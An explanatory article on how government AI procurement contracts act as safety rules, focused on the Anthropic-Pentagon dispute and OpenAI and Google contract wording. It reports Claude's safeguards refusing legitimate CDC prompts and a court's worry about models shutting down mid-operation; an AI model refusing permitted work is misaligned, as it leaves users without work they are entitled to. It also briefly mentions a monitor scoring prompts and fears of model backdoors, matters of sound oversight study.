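# Contract terms between governments and AI vendors as de facto safety regulation

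## How governments buy AI, and how a contract term can work as a safety rule

Governments usually buy access to AI models from private companies rather than build their own. The contract sets the price, the length of the deal and the conditions of use. Some of those conditions affect safety, such as what the agency may do with the model, who controls its filters, who may test it and who may switch it off. Where no statute covers a particular use, the contract may contain the only specific rule on it.

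In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, uses the term "regulation by contract" for government purchase terms that impose rules a legislature or regulator could have set instead. Tillipman argues that agreements between the US government and individual vendors increasingly set the rules for military AI, and that they do it badly. A contract binds only its parties, who can rewrite it in private, whereas a statute comes out of public debate and covers everyone within its scope until the legislature changes it.

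Such terms can still have a wide effect in practice. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and its requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). A company that changes its product or policies to win such a large customer may well keep the change for others.

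In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk (a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems) under two laws. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

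### From the developer to the government user

A typical deal has four parties. The agency is the customer. The prime contractor holds the contract with the agency and often supplies another company's model inside its own product. A cloud host runs the servers, and the developer trains the model. One firm can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, both develops and hosts models.

The Pentagon's use of Claude shows how the paperwork for government AI can be split among several companies. R&D World reported that in November 2024 Anthropic formed a partnership with Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services to bring Claude into secure government systems. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through such partners' platforms.

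The first document in the chain is an agreement that binds Anthropic and the platform partner. It includes Anthropic's usage policy, which lists the purposes customers agree not to use the model for. The partners agreed to a looser policy than the one for ordinary commercial customers. It allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but kept the two limits that later caused the trouble.

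The next party is the cloud host, which has its own agreements covering the servers. The cloud provider and the Pentagon each test a new Claude model before it goes into use, and Anthropic only answers their questions. The last agreement is the prime contract between the partner and the Pentagon, under which the partner sells its platform. An intelligence analyst who uses the platform has signed no agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's usage policy applies to the analyst only if the partner has included it in its contract with the agency, and if the analyst violates the policy, Anthropic's claim would ordinarily be against the partner. The Pentagon's memorandum on the supply chain risk likewise located the terms in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

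In July 2025 Anthropic opened a second channel by signing an agreement directly with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Reading only that agreement could mislead someone about which terms governed Claude in the field because, as Tillipman points out, the rights and restrictions may be in a separate commercial contract between the developer and the firm that builds the platform.

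In procurement law, flow-down means passing a contract's duties from the prime contractor to its suppliers. For example, an agency may write a security duty into the prime contract and require the prime contractor to put the same duty into its subcontracts. A developer's limits on use have to pass in the opposite direction, from the supplier up to the customer, and the customer has to accept them.

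A vendor's usage policy can be part of a signed government contract and still give way to a higher-ranking clause that permits a use the policy forbids. Government contracts combine many documents, so they need an order of precedence, the rule for which document prevails when two conflict. In 2018 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, issued a rule that ranked software licences fourth, behind the schedule of what the government is buying and several standard government clauses. The rule also clarified that GSA's clause on unenforceable terms prevails over a vendor's commercial agreement.

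### The main buying routes in the United States

The way an agency buys AI determines whose terms are the starting point. Tillipman describes the purchasing routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026), and they differ more than one would expect from the public argument about Anthropic.

Most federal purchases fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Agencies most often buy AI as ordinary software under Part 12, which covers commercial products. HSToday's *The Real Stakes in the DOW vs. Anthropic AI Battle* explains the decades-old premise that the government licenses a technology and the vendor keeps its intellectual property. Under Part 12, the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, apply by default. The agency can ask for wider rights than other customers get,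 but the vendor has to agree and often wants something in return. Many agencies don't buy AI separately but add Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini to an existing office-software agreement, and they would have to reopen the whole agreement to change the AI terms.

Part 15 gives agencies more room to negotiate their own terms than any other part of the FAR. It is also slow and involves a lot of procedure, so agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

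Under the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA negotiates a master agreement with a vendor, and agencies then order under it. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have Claude for up to a year for $1, and it has since arranged for agencies to buy ChatGPT through the same schedule. An agency that orders this way is bound by the master terms and has little authority to change them. Of the routes for buying AI, this is the one where a contract comes closest to working like a regulation, because one negotiation sets the terms for every agency that orders.

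The FAR does not cover "other transaction" agreements. Congress allows them for research, prototypes and some production, and the two sides negotiate the terms. AI companies like them. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they wanted flexible, negotiated contracts that could be awarded quickly, and that traditional defence contract law was among the biggest obstacles to working with the Pentagon. But these agreements don't come with the FAR's ready-made clauses and dispute process, so any protection has to be negotiated.

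The Pentagon used this route in mid-2025 for its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to CDAO, the office that made the awards, each agreement had a $200 million ceiling. A ceiling is the most the agency may spend under an agreement, not a commitment to spend that much. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000, with only $1,999,998, or about one percent, committed at the time of award. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, showed the same two figures for Anthropic in August 2025. Later amendments can commit more money, but the ceiling is a poor guide to what either side would lose by ending the agreement.

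### Three kinds of harm

People who argue about "safety terms" in these contracts are often talking about different dangers. A customer may use a model that works well to do something harmful. A model may fail at a task it was not reliable enough for. Or someone may steal data from the system or tamper with the system itself.

All of these appear in the Anthropic case. The company objected to mass surveillance largely because of harmful use. It held that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably enough, given how much harm a mistake could do. Both limits were in the same policy, but a better model would weaken the case for the limit on autonomous warfare and, if anything, strengthen the case for the limit on surveillance.

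The Pentagon cited the danger of tampering and warned in its memorandum of hidden biases and backdoors. The supply chain risk statute that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Security certification and cybersecurity clauses address this sort of risk, but a list of forbidden uses does not.

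A contract term meant to reduce one danger can increase another. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Safeguards meant for the general public made the service less reliable for this legitimate user by blocking some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners had to adapt the service to the agency's work. In an opinion quoted by Reuters, the appeals court's majority worried about a more serious version of this problem: "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of a military operation.

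### Five links between a term and its effect

For a contract term to change what happens in practice, five things have to be true:

1. The parties have actually agreed to it.
2. It covers the case at hand.
3. Someone can see a breach.
4. Someone who sees the breach can act on it.
5. The customer cannot simply switch to another vendor.

Outsiders often cannot establish the first. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on more than 400 pages obtained through a records lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. One document listed OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" among the company's deliverables. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI said that this was a draft and that it had rejected the language. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the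 signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said that it was not the final version. If the government's own lawyer can give two answers about whether a document is the signed contract, public debate about what "the contract" requires has a weak basis.

What a contract term covers depends on how the contract defines its words. OpenAI's amended agreement with the Pentagon bars "intentionally" using the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman notes that unless the contract defines "domestic surveillance", the two sides could dispute whether the ban covers information about Americans that turns up incidentally during another task.

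Anthropic cannot see how Claude Gov is used. A monitor attached to the model gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The court order describes the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". People inside the Pentagon might notice a breach, but Anthropic would probably learn of one from a leak or a news report.

A vendor's remedies are also limited. Under a FAR contract, a company in dispute with the government typically has to keep performing until the case is resolved, and if it wins, it usually gets only money. Under an other transaction agreement, it has only the remedies it negotiated. Ending the contract stops future use but doesn't undo past use. A technical block can avoid much of this problem if the vendor is allowed to keep it running, because a filter can refuse a request without anyone having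 to witness a violation or sue.

In 2026 the last link failed more visibly than the others. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* reported that by May seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had agreed to supply classified networks on "lawful operational use" terms. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was nearly complete. It had taken about seven months. At the outset, according to a Washington Post account that Tillipman cites, commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Anthropic's refusal took the Pentagon time and effort to work around, but it does not seem to have prevented the Pentagon from using AI for any purpose.

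Switching has the opposite effect when the term binds the vendor, as duties on testing, disclosure and security do. The agency enforces these terms, and its leverage comes from a credible threat to leave, which an agency locked into one supplier cannot make. In Washington Technology, Tillipman argues that the greater failure is that agencies buy through fast commercial routes without securing adequate audit rights, transparency or protection against lock-in.

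## Acceptable-use clauses: the limits vendors place on government customers

AI companies write usage policies for all their customers and then adjust them for governments. Anthropic publishes its commercial policy in full but keeps the terms it negotiates with defence customers confidential, so the commercial text is the easiest place to see how an acceptable-use clause works. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. An older version, from September 2025, applied during the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that version, which added a section on hacking and attacks on computer networks.

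### The parts of the clause

An acceptable-use clause starts with a prohibited purpose. Anthropic's commercial customers may not use Claude to develop, design or test weapons, or to operate weapons software, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". They also may not use it to track people without consent by monitoring where they go, what they say or whom they associate with.

A prohibition's scope depends on its definitions. Anthropic's surveillance rule covers the analysis of previously collected data as well as live monitoring, so a customer can't avoid it by buying old location records and asking Claude to sort them. OpenAI's rule was looser. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a report that OpenAI's policy restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may leave room for monitoring that the law permits. The difference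 matters little for a private stalker, but a government agency can usually cite some legal authority for what it does, so the word "unauthorized" could remove most of the limit on agencies.

Anthropic's policy makes exceptions for tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account, and for anonymised analysis and legal research by police and courts. A much broader exception lets Anthropic sign contracts that adapt the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic itself judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. The policy sets no upper limit on what such a contract may allow.

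The last part covers the consequences of a breach. Anthropic need only suspect a violation to warn the customer, slow or limit the service, or suspend or end access. This gives the company a quick remedy on its ordinary commercial service, but a much weaker one on a classified network, where it can neither see nor stop a breach.

### From the commercial policy to the Pentagon's terms

On its face, the commercial policy applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who use it inside another company's product. For the limits to reach a government analyst, though, they must still be included in the prime contractor's agreement with the agency. Tillipman identifies Palantir's Maven Smart System as the platform that carries Claude on classified networks.

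The vendor's terms seem to have reached the government through the prime contractor. When the Pentagon set out its case against Anthropic in March 2026, it complained that the company had questioned a use of Claude that was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" in the prime contractor's deal. By defending the use on those grounds, the Pentagon treated the terms as relevant, whether or not it agreed with them.

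Anthropic loosened those terms in stages. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* described the first exceptions, written in 2024 for a few selected agencies. They permitted legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on weapons work, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed, and the exceptions covered only models at the second level of the company's own risk scale. By January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon's platform partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

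| Use | Commercial policy, November 2026 | Terms for Pentagon platforms, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Prohibited where it means tracking people without consent | Allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Prohibited without the system owner's authorisation | Allowed |
| Surveillance | No tracking of any person without consent | No mass surveillance of Americans |
| Weapons | No design, testing or operation, including targeting | No lethal autonomous warfare |

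The limits in the bottom two rows caused the trouble, though they are already far narrower than their commercial counterparts. The surveillance limit now covers only mass surveillance of Americans, rather than the tracking of any person. The weapons limit covers only weapons that kill without a human decision, rather than all weapons. The change also showed in practice. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman, Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign, which the commercial policy forbids outright.

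In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two in the table, which the Pentagon had operated under since it began using Claude.

### Why Anthropic kept the two bans

The case for the weapons ban rests mainly on reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved (Amodei, 2026). He did not oppose them in principle. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But he objected that today's models make too many mistakes. He had offered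 to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted.

Amodei also argued that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to match the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. A more accurate model would not by itself provide that oversight or those guardrails.

The main argument for limits on surveillance is that the law has not caught up with AI. Amodei pointed out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine millions of them into a picture of each person's life, a task that used to take more labour than any agency could spare. Every step may be lawful even though no legislature decided to permit the result.

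Congress could answer this argument by passing a law on purchased data. Anthropic raised a smaller point about reliability here too, telling the Pentagon that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for its limits would still apply if its models improved and the law changed. Urwin (2026), in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why*, quotes a company statement that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Someone who believes that would still object if Congress expressly authorised it. In a long essay published in January 2026, Amodei also called for "bright red lines" on both surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The weapons ban therefore had a political motive as well as a technical one, and Anthropic would not necessarily drop it once the error rate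 fell.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so it is puzzling that the talks failed. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the most detailed account of the sticking points, but it warrants some caution because thezvi sympathises with Anthropic and relies partly on unnamed sources. According to thezvi, the two sides had probably come close to acceptable wording on weapons. One obstacle was a sentence in which the Pentagon promised to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers feared that these two words would let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate.

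Anthropic and the Pentagon found it harder to agree on surveillance. According to thezvi, Anthropic offered late in the talks to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main US statute on intelligence wiretaps, as long as Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. He writes that the Pentagon insisted on that analysis. If he is right, the Pentagon could still have been sincere in saying that it planned no mass surveillance, because it may not count the analysis of purchased data as surveillance.

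### The offer of exceptions by telephone

The two sides give very different accounts of a December 4, 2025 meeting between Anthropic's leaders and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. In a March 2026 court declaration, Michael said they had told him that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic "in real time" to seek authorisation for an exception to one of the company's limits. He had already written, in the memorandum that justified the supply chain risk designation, that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

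Anthropic rejects that description. In a statement after the designation, it wrote that it had never believed a private company should take part in operational decisions, and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The court read Michael's "approval role" as referring to the offer of exceptions.

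It seems fairly well established that the two sides discussed exceptions and that Michael's accusation arose from that discussion. What Anthropic meant is contested. It could have been offering some flexibility in an emergency the contract's drafters had not foreseen. Michael's version comes from one party to a lawsuit and was written about two weeks after the other party sued.

Even on the friendlier reading, an exception that depended on a phone call was poorly designed. A commander can plan around a fixed ban, because everyone knows in advance what the model may not do. With a phone call, a company executive has to approve or refuse a particular operation, possibly within minutes and without the classified facts. Anthropic said it did not want that role. Urwin describes the Pentagon as unwilling to accept case-by-case permission, since it would be slow and could always end in a refusal.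 Writing the exceptions into the contract beforehand would have avoided the problem, but the parties would have had to anticipate the emergencies.

### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

The government's lawyers cited two incidents as reasons to distrust Anthropic. The earlier one occurred in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Both sides agree on the basic facts but disagree about what the incident implies about Anthropic. The government sees it as part of a pattern that had led it to lose trust in the company. The district court saw nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the matter.

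The refusals came from technical safeguards, not from either of the disputed bans. These safeguards act on the content of a request, so they can block a use that an agency's contract permits. Anthropic now acknowledges this in its commercial policy, which states that a blocked request does not in itself mean the user has broken the rules. The company also runs programmes through which users in the life sciences and cybersecurity can apply for adjusted safeguards. For a government customer, a negotiated exception has little effect until someone changes the filters to match it.

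### The question about the Maduro operation

In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. It later emerged that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation, and Urwin says the open feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with that news.

Michael's memorandum accused "Anthropic leadership" of questioning the use of its technology during active military operations. His later declaration described only a comment by one unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. The district court calls this the "Operation Incident", and press reports describe it as a question about the Maduro raid.

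Nobody has established what the executive wanted to know. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was worried that Claude might not be up to the task, that the operation was wrong or illegal, or about something else. Any supplier might ask about performance, but a question about legality, put to a business partner rather than to the Pentagon, would give a military customer more reason for concern.

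Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use of its AI in the raid. Before the Pentagon imposed any sanctions, Amodei told it that the company did not object to the use, and the government does not dispute that he said this. thezvi also reports that Anthropic had no problem with the raid. By the Pentagon's own account, the contract allowed the use, so there was no breach. The incident mattered because it made officials wonder what Anthropic might do in a later operation that it liked less.

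### Earlier military limits, and their loosening

Google faced a similar conflict in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). It then published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

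Those principles were a promise about what Google would build. No customer signed them, and Google could withdraw them without anyone's consent. It removed the pledge in February 2025. OpenAI's limit was closer to an acceptable-use clause, since its terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses by customers, but OpenAI dropped that ban in 2024, as Biddle notes. Anthropic also loosened its limits over the same two years, though it kept the last two. A company can change a published policy on its own, whereas a signed contract can require the other party's consent, which helps whichever party prefers the existing terms.

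In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter of protest when news of the likely deal leaked, and about a thousand eventually signed, but this time management did not give way. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs had weakened their position, and one said Google had made it harder to organise internally. Google could also point out that its main competitors had accepted the same language.

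The Google agreement states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Anthropic wanted to exclude nearly the same purposes. But experts told Nolan that the wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. In an acceptable-use clause, the customer agrees not to do something, and the Pentagon has not agreed to that here because the wording is only "should not."

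Project Maven itself outlived Google's departure. Its name survives in Palantir's Maven Smart System, the same platform that later brought Claude into classified work.

### Should a vendor hold a veto?

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February 2026 that their concerns were "understandable" and that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Three days later he publicly accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

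One objection to these limits is about legitimacy. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress can question both of them, but nobody elected the chief executive of an AI company. The other objection is practical. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court. The institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology may create an operational risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. On this view, Anthropic's limits are a problem even if they are wise, because a unit in the field might depend on a tool whose maker has reserved the right to object.

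Anthropic replies that a seller may say what its product is fit for. Its usage policy for government work described the excluded uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". In a January 2026 email to Michael, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's conduct of operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Dunbar, arguing for the company in the appeals court, said the government can decline to buy a model that does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

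That reply is convincing for autonomous weapons. A manufacturer knows things about its product's failures that the buyer does not, and any army can use a warning that the product will kill the wrong people. The reply is much less convincing for surveillance, because Claude may be very well suited to combing through purchased data. The company then has to argue instead that a private firm may refuse to sell its work for a purpose it finds wrong. Many people accept that claim in general, but here it means that a firm may decline to help with something elected officials consider lawful and useful.

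How close the limits came to a veto depends on their form. A list of excluded uses, agreed in advance, leaves every operational decision with the military, which has to use something else for the excluded tasks. The Pentagon worked under such a list for about two years, and during that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Requiring the military to phone the vendor for permission is far closer to a veto, and so is letting the vendor withdraw the model during an operation. A vendor also cannot veto a use it does not know about. Biddle reports that Amodei did not know, when Bloomberg News asked him, whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran.

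Whether a government that dislikes a vendor's limits can buy elsewhere also depends on which other vendors are selling. The advice to do so was not much help to the Pentagon while Claude was the only advanced model on its classified networks, but it became more useful once competitors had agreed to supply those networks.

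## "Any lawful use" clauses and what the word "lawful" covers

In late 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". The demand became general policy on January 9, 2026, when the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy in a six-page memorandum from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth.

In a passage on "responsible AI", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Such a contract might be for a chatbot that helps payroll clerks, software that plans air strikes, or a platform that contains another company's model. In the last case, the prime contractor would need the same permission from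 the model's developer. Defense One (2026) took the order to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general.

The memorandum binds Pentagon officials, but a company is bound by the term only if it signs a contract containing it. The 180 days ended on July 8. After the memorandum came out, LexBlog noted that the Pentagon had not yet released the standard language. No such clause seems to have appeared since in the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, where a permanent rule for its contracts would normally go. In the meantime, officials have negotiated the phrase with each company, and the wording varies. OpenAI's contract has "all lawful purposes", while Google's reportedly has "any lawful government purpose". The licence GSA has proposed for civilian agencies also uses Google's phrase, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules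 would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026).

### OpenAI's wording, before and after the amendment

OpenAI reached its agreement on classified work on February 27, 2026, which thezvi says was two days after talks began. The next day, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which includes what the company called the relevant language. The rest of the contract is not public.

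The published text begins by permitting the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon decides what its operations require, and the text does not identify the protocols, so those two phrases give OpenAI little to enforce.

The Pentagon also agrees not to use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where some other rule already requires human control. On the same web page, OpenAI states its own red line without that condition, ruling out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Someone who read only the red lines would misunderstand what the Pentagon had promised. OpenAI says it also relies on other protections, such as running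 the model only in the cloud.

Under the original wording on surveillance, the Pentagon had to handle private information in line with a list of laws and with directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The wording also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (roughly, citizens and permanent residents). The word "unconstrained" makes this a very weak restriction, because nearly all government monitoring has some constraint, such as a stated purpose or a limit on how long an agency may keep the data. Read literally, the clause forbids only monitoring without any limits, which would probably be illegal anyway. The Pentagon could also argue that information is not "private" if any company can buy it.

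Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the company had moved too fast, and OpenAI published an amendment on March 2. The amendment states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals, and that the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

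The word "intentionally" makes a breach depend on the user's purpose. An analyst who studies a foreign network and collects data on thousands of its American contacts can say that he did not intend to monitor them, and OpenAI would struggle to prove otherwise. An agency that sets out to profile Americans could not use this defense.

The ban also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean either that it adds to existing law or that it forbids only what the law already forbids. The sentence about commercial data favours the first reading, because the law mostly allows agencies to buy such data, and the sentence would add almost nothing if it only restated the law. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whom thezvi quotes, thought that the amendment, if carried out in good faith, went beyond current law and added a needed restriction.

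OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The two sentences of new contract language that OpenAI published do not include this promise, so its legal force is unclear.

### Google's reported wording

Less is known about Google's April 2026 agreement. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the full contract is classified, and the public knows its terms from a report in The Information that relied on an anonymous source inside the company. Any reading of the contract is provisional, since a single word can matter a great deal.

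In the reported text of Google's agreement, the sentence on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons uses the words "should not". OpenAI's contract uses "will not" and "shall not" in the equivalent places. Procurement lawyers take this difference seriously. The FAR has long defined "shall" as imperative and "should" as an expected course of action to be followed unless inappropriate. Google's agreement may fall outside the FAR, but lawyers on both sides would have known the distinction.

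The phrase that ends the sentence, "without appropriate human oversight and control," may apply only to autonomous weapons or to surveillance as well. If it covers surveillance, even the advice against mass surveillance no longer applies once a suitable official is supervising it. The Pentagon would probably decide what is appropriate, as with the "as appropriate" wording that Anthropic's lawyers resisted.

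According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*, the agreement also denies Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Without that term, Google might have argued that the two sides shared an understanding about surveillance and that it could decline to support uses that violated that understanding. Now it can object only if a decision is unlawful, and it would have to find out about the decision and then show that the government's lawyers were wrong to approve it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported.

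Fortune (2026) describes the terms that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted as similar to Google's. That establishes that they agreed to the general permission, but not whether their contracts use "should not", use "shall not" or omit the sentence.

### What surveillance law allows

Once the vendor's own list of prohibited uses is gone, the limits on surveillance come from the Constitution, statutes, executive orders and the Pentagon's internal rules. They restrict intercepting communications much more tightly than analyzing data an agency has bought.

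The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and a search usually requires a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of a person's movements. The Court called its decision narrow, and it did not address records that companies sell voluntarily. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data.

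The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before conducting "electronic surveillance" inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Each of the statute's definitions of that term involves using a device to acquire communications or other information. Downloading a file from a data broker involves no wiretap, so an agency's lawyers can argue that FISA does not apply.

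Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that FISA does not cover. It requires agencies to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they collect information about US persons. These procedures are looser for publicly available information, which the Pentagon's 2016 manual defines to include information the public can get by subscription or purchase. A president can amend the order without congressional approval.

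Carson writes that intelligence agencies can already analyse US persons with commercial databases "without recourse". That is broadly right about the main surveillance laws, but other statutes also limit surveillance, so an "any lawful use" clause does exclude some of it. The Privacy Act of 1974, for example, restricts the records that federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which would include attending a church or a protest, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. The Posse Comitatus Act, which OpenAI's contract mentions, limits the use of the military for domestic policing.

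### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

The main policy filling the gap for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for itself. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators of weapons with autonomous functions be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It also requires rigorous testing and, with some exceptions, makes senior officials responsible for overseeing such weapons from development to use.

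Under the directive, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself can pass the review. What counts as "appropriate" judgment varies with the weapon and the setting, and a commander may exercise that judgment when deciding to launch the weapon rather than at the moment it fires. People sometimes mistakenly describe the directive as a ban on killer robots, or as a rule that a human must approve every shot.

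OpenAI's clause bans the independent direction of weapons only where some rule "requires human control", but the directive's central phrase is "human judgment". If the Pentagon's lawyers distinguish judgment from control, as US officials have often done in debates about autonomous weapons, they could argue that the directive never triggers the ban. OpenAI could reply that both sides plainly had the directive in mind, since the next sentence of the contract cites it. That reply is reasonable, but using the directive's own words would have avoided the argument.

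The directive also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. A language model that proposes targets for an officer to approve may well fall outside the directive as office software, even if the officer approves nearly everything. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition.

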